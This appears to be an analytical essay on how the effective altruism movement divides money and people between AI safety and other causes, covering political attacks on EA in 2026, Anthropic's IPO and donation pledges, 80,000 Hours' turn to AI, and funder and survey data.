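In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A memo by an outside adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House, accusing the movement of building an "AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over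 families" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*).

The memo supports Zabel's point about people hindering each other. It used the movement's concern for animals, foreigners and future people to discredit warnings about AI, though the warnings don't depend on those concerns. The association also harms effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complains that a movement that paid for bed nets is now known for saying that AI will kill everyone, which many of its members don't believe.

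Dropping the label offers limited protection. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, but the memo still named her and her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* attacked the Horizon Institute partly over the earlier jobs of its co-founder and a senior director. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* tied an AI standards group to the movement partly because one of its leaders had an EA Forum account and had spoken at a conference in 2016. Critics can draw a connection from very little contact, though such contact is poor evidence of a plot. The bank's security engineer has no such history, but critics could still object to whoever funds the employer.

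It is hard to tell how much the attacks have harmed AI safety. They haven't made the public less worried. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Not everyone in the administration opposes AI safety, either. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* reports that Trump's chief of staff and treasury secretary had pushed for more oversight of new models. So an official might welcome advice on AI risk and still avoid hiring a known effective altruist, which would make direct recruitment most valuable for government jobs.

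Some EA Forum members wanted the movement to fight back. In the discussion under *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, one member found that Wikipedia's article on effective altruism was getting far fewer visits than during the FTX scandal. Visits had also fallen a lot over the latest 30 days. But page views measure curiosity and can't show whether a congressional office has quietly rejected an applicant.

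Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that the scrutiny was a chance to open up, because people were now curious about the movement. He admitted that its ideas are strange enough that people can sincerely misunderstand them, and said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. The Centre may also return to comparing causes. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, someone who worked on the site expects the Centre's strategy from 2027 to start covering the question of how to do the most good. That would strengthen the broader route but do little to find the security specialists the experts wanted most.

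## Does new money from AI companies make talent scarcer?

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of their stock. If they do, effective altruists may again have more money than people who can use it well, as Todd thought they did in 2021.

Money and people do more good together than apart. A simple model is

good done = √(money × people)

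If money quadruples while the number of people stays the same, an extra person does twice as much good as before and an extra dollar half as much. A funder who would once have paid up to $200,000 for one more suitable person should now pay up to $800,000.

New money doesn't automatically strengthen the case for moving people into AI safety. If every cause gets four times as much money, people become twice as valuable in all of them, so someone who leaves global health also gives up twice as much as before. If only AI safety's money quadruples, a mover needs only half the productivity previously required to do more good there than by staying. Someone who had to be 60 per cent as productive as in their old job would now need to be only 30 per cent as productive.

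The model works less well for charities that need few extra staff to spend more. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, one obstacle was that recipients need mobile phones, so GiveDirectly found investors to pay for a larger supply. An extra dollar should always do at least as much good as giving it to a poor household.

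### Promises and payments

Early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the donations pledged by Anthropic's seven co-founders were worth about $37.8 billion. Each had pledged 80 per cent of their wealth and owned about 1.8 per cent of the company. The pledges have since tripled in value because Anthropic's value rose. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put them at $79.4 billion, using the latest private share price. At the $83 a share that investors paid in the public offering, they are worth $112 billion.

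The other large sums are the staff's pledges, a new fund that Anthropic controls, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The staff and fund figures below are TechCrunch's estimates, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The figures for the foundation's holdings and 2025 grants come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and those for its more recent grants come from TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

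| | Promised or held | Known payments and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | Timing and recipients undecided |
| Anthropic's staff | $23 billion, plus $53 billion in matching shares from the company | Gifts of shares in August, which Anthropic matched with about $2 billion in stock |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Recipients undecided |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | $41 million in 2025; $1 billion approved in the past eight months, with several hundred million paid |

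Most of the Anthropic money can't reach charities yet. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, to sell. The co-founders must wait up to a year. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable.

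Anthropic staff's gifts in August are the best evidence that some of this money is real. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the company matched these gifts with $2 billion, according to its prospectus. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that long-serving staff donate, and one for each that newer staff donate. These ratios imply that staff gave between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, for a total of $2.7 billion to $4 billion. For comparison, a commenter on Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) put all funding related to effective altruism at about $900 million a year.

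Some of those shares have probably gone into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants whenever they like. Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, writes in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) that such funds pay out 20 to 25 per cent of their assets a year on average. At that rate, the August gifts would lead to $0.5 billion to $1 billion in grants in the first year, to whatever causes the donors choose.

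Anthropic's own fund may do little for independent AI safety organisations. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its safety research will stay in-house and that the fund might support traditional non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly.

### How to prepare for it

Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argued in December 2025 that people who share the Anthropic donors' outlook should give sooner. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and someone has $200,000 to add. If they split it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If they give it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. Moving the second $100,000 to this year raises this year's budget by 9 per cent, while leaving it for next year would raise that budget by only 1 per cent. If returns are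 logarithmic, that $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good now.

Kaufman's main concern was that organisations take time to grow, which he had learned from running his own project. If a charity can at most double its staff each year, one that starts with 10 people can have 20 after a year and 40 after two. If an early donation lets it start with 12, it can have 24 and then 48, as long as later funding covers their salaries.

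One commenter doubted that the timing mattered so much, because Coefficient Giving and GiveWell should already be moving money to the years when it does the most good. They seem to be doing this in global health, where Coefficient Giving increased its support for GiveWell partly because it expected much more funding for such work in future. Kaufman's argument is stronger for small organisations that no large funder has assessed, because they get no such help.

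His post cited a prediction market's estimate that Anthropic would go public around June 2027, and a possible valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months earlier than that estimate, at five times that valuation. Most staff still can't sell their shares, so a donor who wants to help a charity prepare for the new money has until about May.

In February 2026, Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving, thought the prospect of more money made it a good time to start working directly on important problems, especially by founding organisations or testing projects that could later use large sums. People who start now could fill the senior posts that will open once the money arrives. He expected earning to give to become less valuable, since doubling a cause's funding might halve the good that the next dollar does.

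Anschell also expected recruitment to become more valuable, because newcomers would have more jobs available and might do more good in them. His advice therefore supports recruiting new people at least as much as moving effective altruists into AI safety. A graduate could follow it by joining an animal charity that expects to grow.

In 2022, many people started projects relying on money that FTX had promised. Kaufman told Transformer that Anthropic's case is different, because nobody could claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. But the share price can still fall. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder.

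Ransohoff tried to estimate how much capacity is missing. At May 2026 valuations, she counted $370 billion, made up of $220 billion at the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from Anthropic's staff. If the donors spent a tenth of this each year, they would give away $37 billion annually. (Transformer's similar figure was for the founders' entire pledges, not a single year of giving.) She thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' values doubled and donors spent faster.

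Americans already give about $600 billion a year, so charities as a whole could absorb the extra money. But Ransohoff doubted that enough charities would appeal to these donors. By her count, $50 billion a year would pay for 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that spends about $10 million a year.

If AI safety received even a small share of this money, it would run out of suitable people to hire. One per cent of $37 billion is $370 million. If each worker costs $200,000 a year, that would pay for 1,850 people for one year, more than McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

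Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) predicts that AI wealth will transform less than outsiders think, and recalls similar excitement over the Giving Pledge and MacKenzie Scott's donations. The OpenAI Foundation's record so far supports this, since $1 billion in eight months is less than a tenth of the rate Ransohoff assumed. *Silicon Valley Can’t See Half the Social Sector*, which is also sceptical of her essay, says she argues that the new donors doubt whether existing charities can absorb so much money. If those donors are wrong, the shortage of suitable organisations in health and poverty work may be smaller than she fears, but AI safety has far fewer established organisations.

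### Which people become scarcer?

More money for every cause makes a general appeal to move into AI safety less persuasive. For example, a large grant could let farm animal charities hire some of their keen volunteers, so the cause would grow without drawing people away from other work. Shorb expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

New money could make the departure of someone like the malaria charity's programme manager either less harmful or more harmful. If the charity's budget doubles, it can offer her successor a better salary, which may reduce the harm of her leaving. But if no good successor exists, her leaving does more harm than before, because the charity now has money it can't spend well without her. She should ask how hard she would be to replace before assuming that a richer charity can spare her.

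The case for moving is stronger for experienced grantmakers. AI safety has only a few dozen, and each must direct more money as donations grow. Hazell reports that as Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled to three grant investigators, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, an increase of about $50 million for each investigator added. Hazell says the good done per dollar stayed about the same, though the team was judging its own work. Someone who made a $50 million portfolio 2 per cent more effective would add as much as a donor giving $1 million a year.

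But the best candidates in other causes have become scarcer too. GiveWell's researchers, for example, also have more money to allocate. AI safety organizations could look first for grantmakers who have already trained a successor, or hire from the many foundations outside the movement. Similarly, a founder who has handed their charity over to a capable director is easier to spare than one who still runs it.

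Higher salaries can also draw people into AI safety without anyone persuading them to switch causes. Few animal charities could match the salaries METR already offers. If more AI safety organisations raise their salaries, they will attract staff from other causes, but the people who leave won't necessarily be the ones their causes can most easily spare.

### Will donors shape AI safety?

Some campaigners don't expect to benefit from the new money. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which reported the accusation, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

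The rules on donations also put advocacy at a disadvantage. Anthropic's fund can't use its shares for lobbying or political giving. Anschell points out that the company matches its staff's donations only if they go to ordinary charities, and American law limits how much those charities can lobby. An early employee's gift of $1 million in shares becomes $4 million for a research charity but stays at $1 million for a lobbying group, so a donor who thinks lobbying does twice as much good per dollar would still do more good by giving to research.

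Some political work gets money from the AI industry. By early 2026, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and its employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians. Groups that want to stop AI companies from building more powerful models are in a weaker position to get industry money.

Critics worry that donors will decide which safety work gets done. Transformer quoted an EA Forum commenter who expected people in the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Donors could have this influence even if they are sincere. If a new law slows AI development and Anthropic's share price falls, its employees will have less to give away. Many probably joined because they already thought building powerful AI carefully was better than trying to stop it. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits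 at Cornell University, warns in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that non-profits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is".

This would be most harmful in organisations that check AI companies' claims about safety. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who now works there and led the policy's latest revision, has noted that its employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviews. Such donations would give the public reason to doubt even an impartial reviewer.

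METR avoids much of this problem by refusing money from AI companies, from their executives and from the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says it has turned down other donations as well. It can refuse this money because it has other donors and is short of people rather than money. A smaller group that is just starting to evaluate AI systems may not be able to.

Another reply is that the new donors could make AI safety less dependent on a single funder. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in October 2025 that it supplied a large share of the field's philanthropic money, and it asked others to correct its blind spots. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation matching. Anthropic has 5,300 staff, so that is roughly 2,600 people, some of whom may support projects that Coefficient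 Giving has rejected. But they will add little variety if they ask Coefficient Giving to choose for them or all share their employer's assumptions.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, would be glad to see Anthropic's employees spend their money on improving their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. He also thinks paying people to hold a company accountable is always risky, and the whole industry needs some form of accountability. These views are compatible, because donors who understand AI can probably pick good technical research, which other scientists can check, but are less suited to choosing their own critics.

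Donors' preferences also affect who should move. An AI protest group might need an animal advocate with ten years' experience of running campaigns but be unable to pay her, while a richer technical organisation could pay her but might have no use for her skills. Protest groups in this position may still benefit more from someone who earns to give and has no stake in an AI company than from another applicant.

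## How have the organisations divided their effort?

Since 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused almost all its new work on AI, while the Centre for Effective Altruism has deliberately avoided choosing between causes. Coefficient Giving has raised the budgets of nearly all its funds.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also researched and promoted careers in many other causes. In March 2025, it announced that it would shift its focus to AI. It explained on the EA Forum that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people who entered the field soon could still influence them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well and keep up its other work.

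This last reason applies the scarcity assumption to one organisation's staff, and it affects some programmes more than others. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives the example that adding jobs in other causes to the job board takes little effort away from finding AI jobs, while each article on another subject takes the place of one on AI.

At first the job board kept listing posts in other causes but set a higher bar for them. By mid-2025 its staff were spending less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare, and accepted that they might miss lesser-known employers. A year later they decided to drop mid-career and senior posts in those causes.

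Other causes mainly lost new research and publicity. 80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no" research on careers unrelated to AI and would do less to build effective altruism as a whole. It kept its old articles and podcasts online but warned that it might promote them less. It still covers some biological risks, because staff choose subjects by how much the work would help AI go well rather than how closely it relates to AI.

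80,000 Hours admitted that other causes would become more neglected and called the decision a bet that might not pay off. It wrote that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. It invited others to fill the gaps, for example by starting a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It said it was glad that Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, which advises people across many causes, already existed.

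In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" on its website to "AGI within the next decade". Its staff still consider AGI before 2030 plausible, but they now think it is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. They put the chance of either period below 50 per cent. The later dates strengthen the case for recruitment but don't affect the ranking of AI above other causes, and 80,000 Hours kept its strategy. Some forecasters have since brought their dates forward again.

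### What readers objected to

One commenter on the Forum announcement found the new direction valuable but was sad to lose an adviser that covered every cause. The commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AI work under another name and keep at least a small version of the old service, because the organisation had spent 13 years building trust and search rankings that newer projects couldn't quickly match. The commenter also argued that if AI is only five years away, the world needs specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they accept that timeline.

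A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. But a new site would not have settled what to do with its existing staff or its current site, which they thought failed to convey how urgent AI had become. Narrowing the focus could lose some of its audience and even reduce its impact on AI, but staying broad could fail to reach new people.

Under the commenter's plan, 80,000 Hours would have kept only about four people on other causes, a tenth of its roughly 37 full-time staff in 2024.

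Other readers feared that fewer people would get involved in effective altruism. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports that 59 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruists said it was important for their getting involved, a higher share than for anything else. The chief executive of 80,000 Hours answered that its purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, rather than to bring people into the movement.

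This reply explains the decision but doesn't reduce the loss. The 59 per cent figure probably overstates the loss, because respondents could name several influences and many would have joined anyway. Participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes grew in 2025, so there was no sudden collapse. But someone who reads a career guide at 19 may not attend a conference for years, so any decline could take just as long to show.

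80,000 Hours was also criticised for giving the movement no warning. A young member it had helped move from clinical medicine towards biosecurity thought notice would have given other advisers time to expand and university groups time to find new introductory material. Someone replied that 80,000 Hours was independent and that a warning would have achieved little. Another reader preferred a blunt announcement because they thought the movement's institutions had favoured AI for years, but less openly. A few months' notice probably wouldn't have changed the decision, but it could have helped a small organisation such as Probably Good raise money and hire.

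It is also unclear what would make 80,000 Hours change course again. In 2025 it set a "reasonably high threshold" for doing so and planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) promises to change its work if it no longer considers AI the most pressing problem, but gives no examples of evidence that would persuade it of this.

### Results since the change

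80,000 Hours, which helps other organisations find staff, had grown to 50 staff itself by early 2026. In May, *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (Koehler, 2026) advertised eight more jobs and called staff capacity one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks.

The first long film from 80,000 Hours' new video team, about the *AI 2027* scenario, had 5.1 million views within a few months. The organisation's careers advisers became more selective, which cut calls by about 20 per cent, and began to approach people who could contribute to AI safety soon.

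The best evidence on jobs comes from a survey of 91 employers. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* says the organisation learned of about 181 new placements made through its job board. At the 45 employers that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. But the board was also sending more weak candidates than in 2024. The placements cover all causes, and some of the people hired would have found the same jobs without the board.

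Its headhunting service sends employers lists of promising candidates. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it ran 491 searches but learned of only 24 placements it had helped bring about, or about one for every 20 searches. Staff then built an AI tool that cut the human work on a search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. By early 2026, however, they were putting more effort into searches led by people with help from AI, because they thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones.

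Visits to the 80,000 Hours website fell in 2025, but the organisation attributes this mainly to a cut in marketing, so the fall doesn't show that the focus on AI drove readers away. 80,000 Hours now says it has helped more than 1,000 people move their careers to AI risk. That total doesn't show how many moved after March 2025 or how many would have moved without its help.

80,000 Hours both recruits new people into AI safety and tries to move existing effective altruists there, most directly through Rodriguez's appeal. It reallocated its own staff, but its audience is mostly outside effective altruism. At the end of 2024 its newsletter had about 562,500 subscribers, 76 times the number of active effective altruists that Todd estimated in 2021. Even if only a small fraction of subscribers consider AI safety jobs, most of its recruits could be new people.

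### Who advises people in other causes?

The remaining advisers are much smaller. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave Probably Good $2 million in 2024. In February 2025, a month before 80,000 Hours announced its change, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.5 million over three years for Animal Advocacy Careers, according to Longterm Wiki's *Animal Advocacy Careers*. That is $500,000 a year, while 80,000 Hours spent about $10.4 million in 2024. Both advisers may have other donors, and an adviser that serves a single cause needs less money, but neither could have replaced 80,000 Hours within a year.

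These organisations have a good chance of growing, because Coefficient Giving pays for recruitment from more than one budget. Its farm animal programme supports Animal Advocacy Careers, and AI safety has its own grantmakers for recruitment and training. A fund for effective giving and careers supports Probably Good, High Impact Medicine and High Impact Professionals.

Coefficient Giving launched that fund in 2022. By March 2026 it had made more than 60 grants worth over $30 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026). Some of the money helps people change careers, and some goes to research, new charities and fundraising for global health. Coefficient Giving is nearly tripling the fund's budget in 2026.

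Separate budgets protect smaller causes, because an adviser for doctors doesn't have to persuade anyone that medicine matters more than AI. The drawback is that nobody has to ask whether the next dollar spent on recruitment would do more good in another programme.

Leaders had mixed feelings about organising the movement by cause. In the 2023 survey of people invited to the Meta Coordination Forum, they leaned towards building particular fields over building effective altruism (4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7), but against replacing the movement's main conferences with ones devoted to single causes (3.1).

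### The Centre for Effective Altruism stays broad

The Centre for Effective Altruism could have followed 80,000 Hours, because its board was open to other strategies when it was looking for a new chief executive. Zachary Robinson, who got the job, decided against turning it into an AI organisation and against closing, splitting or renaming it. He chose what the Centre calls a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting effective altruism's way of choosing between problems and letting people reach their own conclusions.

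The Centre's strategy for 2025 and 2026 focuses on growth. In 2024 it had deliberately given growth a low priority while it cut spending by 24 per cent and hired more than 20 people. It then began what it describes as the first concerted effort to expand the movement since FTX collapsed. Robinson argued that growth would bring in more careers and donations, and would show funders and potential members that effective altruism had recovered.

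The Centre's plan does not aim for the fastest possible growth. It mentions the risks of attracting dishonest people, weakening the movement's habits of reasoning and giving newcomers a bad first experience. It also treats the movement's reputation and its dependence on one large funder as serious obstacles to lasting growth.

This is the clearest case of expansion among the main organisations, but it doesn't guarantee that other causes will keep their staff. People the Centre recruits may choose AI, as those who become highly engaged often do, and the Centre has to accept that if it is to stay neutral between causes.

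The Centre also raises money for particular causes. In July 2025 it merged with EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants. Zach and Oscar report that the Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. It was the only one of the four funds with a full-time head, and the others did little more than keep running while they waited for one. Donors were apparently willing to give to animals, but the fund needed someone to raise and spend the money.

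EA Funds has since opened a Transformative AI Fund, starting with about $1 million. It replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. The smaller sum for AI is weak evidence of the Centre's priorities, because AI projects can turn to larger funders.

80,000 Hours' chief executive told critics that he didn't expect the whole movement to follow his organisation into AI, and mentioned the Centre's broader approach. The two strategies work better together than either would alone. 80,000 Hours can specialise with less harm to the movement because the Centre still introduces people to every cause, and AI still has a large recruiter while the Centre remains neutral.

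### The largest funder expands almost everything

Coefficient Giving influences other organisations' priorities as well as making grants. In the 2023 survey, leaders rated how far their organisations deferred to it when setting priorities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. In principle, it aims for an extra dollar to do about as much good in one fund as in any other, but it also divides its money among worldviews, which limits how strictly it can apply this rule.

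Berger now wants staff to spend less time on such trade-offs and more on ambitious projects, since nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026. He points out that many of the organisation's best grants required someone to find a founder first, and that the resulting projects were far better than the least promising work it funds. With larger budgets, AI safety can get more money without another cause getting less, which is the funding equivalent of recruiting new people instead of moving existing ones.

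Grants for technical AI safety reached $157 million in 2025, slightly more than Hazell's figure suggests. But Berger warned in March that total AI giving might not rise much in 2026. Grantmakers can spend their limited time on larger grants to existing organisations or on helping to create new ones. A new organisation takes far more work per dollar at first but may use much more money later. Berger would choose to help create new organisations if he couldn't do both. He planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 and was considering higher pay, because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies.

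Global health could absorb money faster. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, increased its 2026 commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, which it calls a "one-off surge". By July, GiveWell had already committed over $400 million, nearly as much as in the whole of 2025. The increase came in the same year that 80,000 Hours removed most global health jobs from its board.

### What leaders and members want

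Surveys have asked both leaders and ordinary members how the movement should divide its resources. These are their average answers:

| | AI | People alive now | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 2023 (38 answers) | 47% | 14% | 12% |
| Leaders, 2024 (25 respondents) | 26.8% | 15.7% (global health) | 14.7% (farm animals) |
| Members, 2024 (about 1,850) | 35.0% (all long-term causes) | 36.6% | 24.3% |

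The 2023 and 2024 surveys asked different questions, so the change in their results doesn't necessarily mean that leaders lost interest in AI. The 2023 survey asked about resources of every kind and what the movement's work should serve, so recruiting people for AI safety could count towards AI. For the 2024 figures in the table, Rethink Priorities asked only about money and offered a longer list of causes, with a separate entry for building effective altruism and related communities, which received 10.2 per cent. Someone who thought AI safety had enough money but too few people could have favoured AI more strongly in 2023 than in 2024 without changing their mind.

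The respondents were also different people, and leaders disagree widely. In 2024, individual answers for AI ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent. In a group of 25, replacing five people who would give AI 80 per cent with five who would give it 30 per cent lowers the average by 10 points.

The wording can't explain the whole difference between the two years. Another question in 2024 was about resources in general and used broad categories. Leaders gave 45.2 per cent to long-term causes, including catastrophic risks, while the matching categories in 2023 total about 74 per cent. The surveys can't show whether this gap arose because leaders changed their views or because the forum invited different leaders.

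Rethink Priorities also compared the 2024 answers with a 2019 survey of leaders. AI's share was similar in both. Global health rose from about 11 to 16 per cent, and farm animal welfare from under 10 to about 15 per cent. The guests had changed between these surveys too, but the comparison gives no sign that leaders wanted to move all resources from other causes to AI.

Members divide resources more evenly than leaders do. The figures in the table come from Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* and, with 10 per cent for other causes, add up to about 106 per cent. Scaled down to total 100, they are 33 per cent for long-term causes, 35 per cent for people alive now and 23 per cent for animals.

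Members also rated each cause separately. According to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, about 70 per cent considered AI a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health that highly. AI was the top priority for 35 per cent, global health for 30 per cent and animal welfare for 21 per cent. In 2015, global health was clearly ahead. Since 2022, ratings have risen only for AI and animal welfare, so support for AI has grown without reducing support for animals.

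### How the money compares

Nobody seems to have published a full account of the movement's spending by cause, so these preferences can be compared with only part of that spending. Technical AI safety received at most 16 per cent of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total. The share for AI as a whole was higher, because Coefficient Giving also pays for policy work and recruitment, but *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that the size of the funder's unpublished AI safety grants is unknown.

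To match the 26.8 per cent that leaders wanted in 2024, Coefficient Giving would have had to spend about $268 million of $1 billion on AI. That is $111 million more than it spent on technical research, and spending on policy and recruitment could plausibly account for the difference. Matching the 47 per cent from 2023 would have taken $313 million more than it spent on technical research, a gap about twice the size of that spending.

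The commitment to GiveWell is much further from what leaders said they wanted. For $1 billion to match the 15.7 per cent they favoured for global health, the movement would have to spend about $6.4 billion a year. Members favoured a much larger share for global health. The commitment is also a one-off, and GiveWell may not spend all of it in 2026, so one year's figures could misrepresent the funder's priorities.

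There are even fewer figures for people. McAleese's 1,100 AI safety workers and Bollard's few thousand farm animal advocates include many who have no connection with effective altruism. The figures therefore don't show how effective altruists are divided between fields, or how many have moved since 80,000 Hours changed its focus.

One leader wrote in 2023 that the movement should split its funding across causes very differently from how it splits its thousand most engaged people. A large grant for malaria treatment can pay mostly for medicine and local health workers, while a grant for AI research pays mostly for researchers and the computers they use. The movement could therefore give most of its money to global health and still send most of its new graduates into AI safety. The survey of members covered only their views on "resources", so it can't show whether they would welcome that arrangement.
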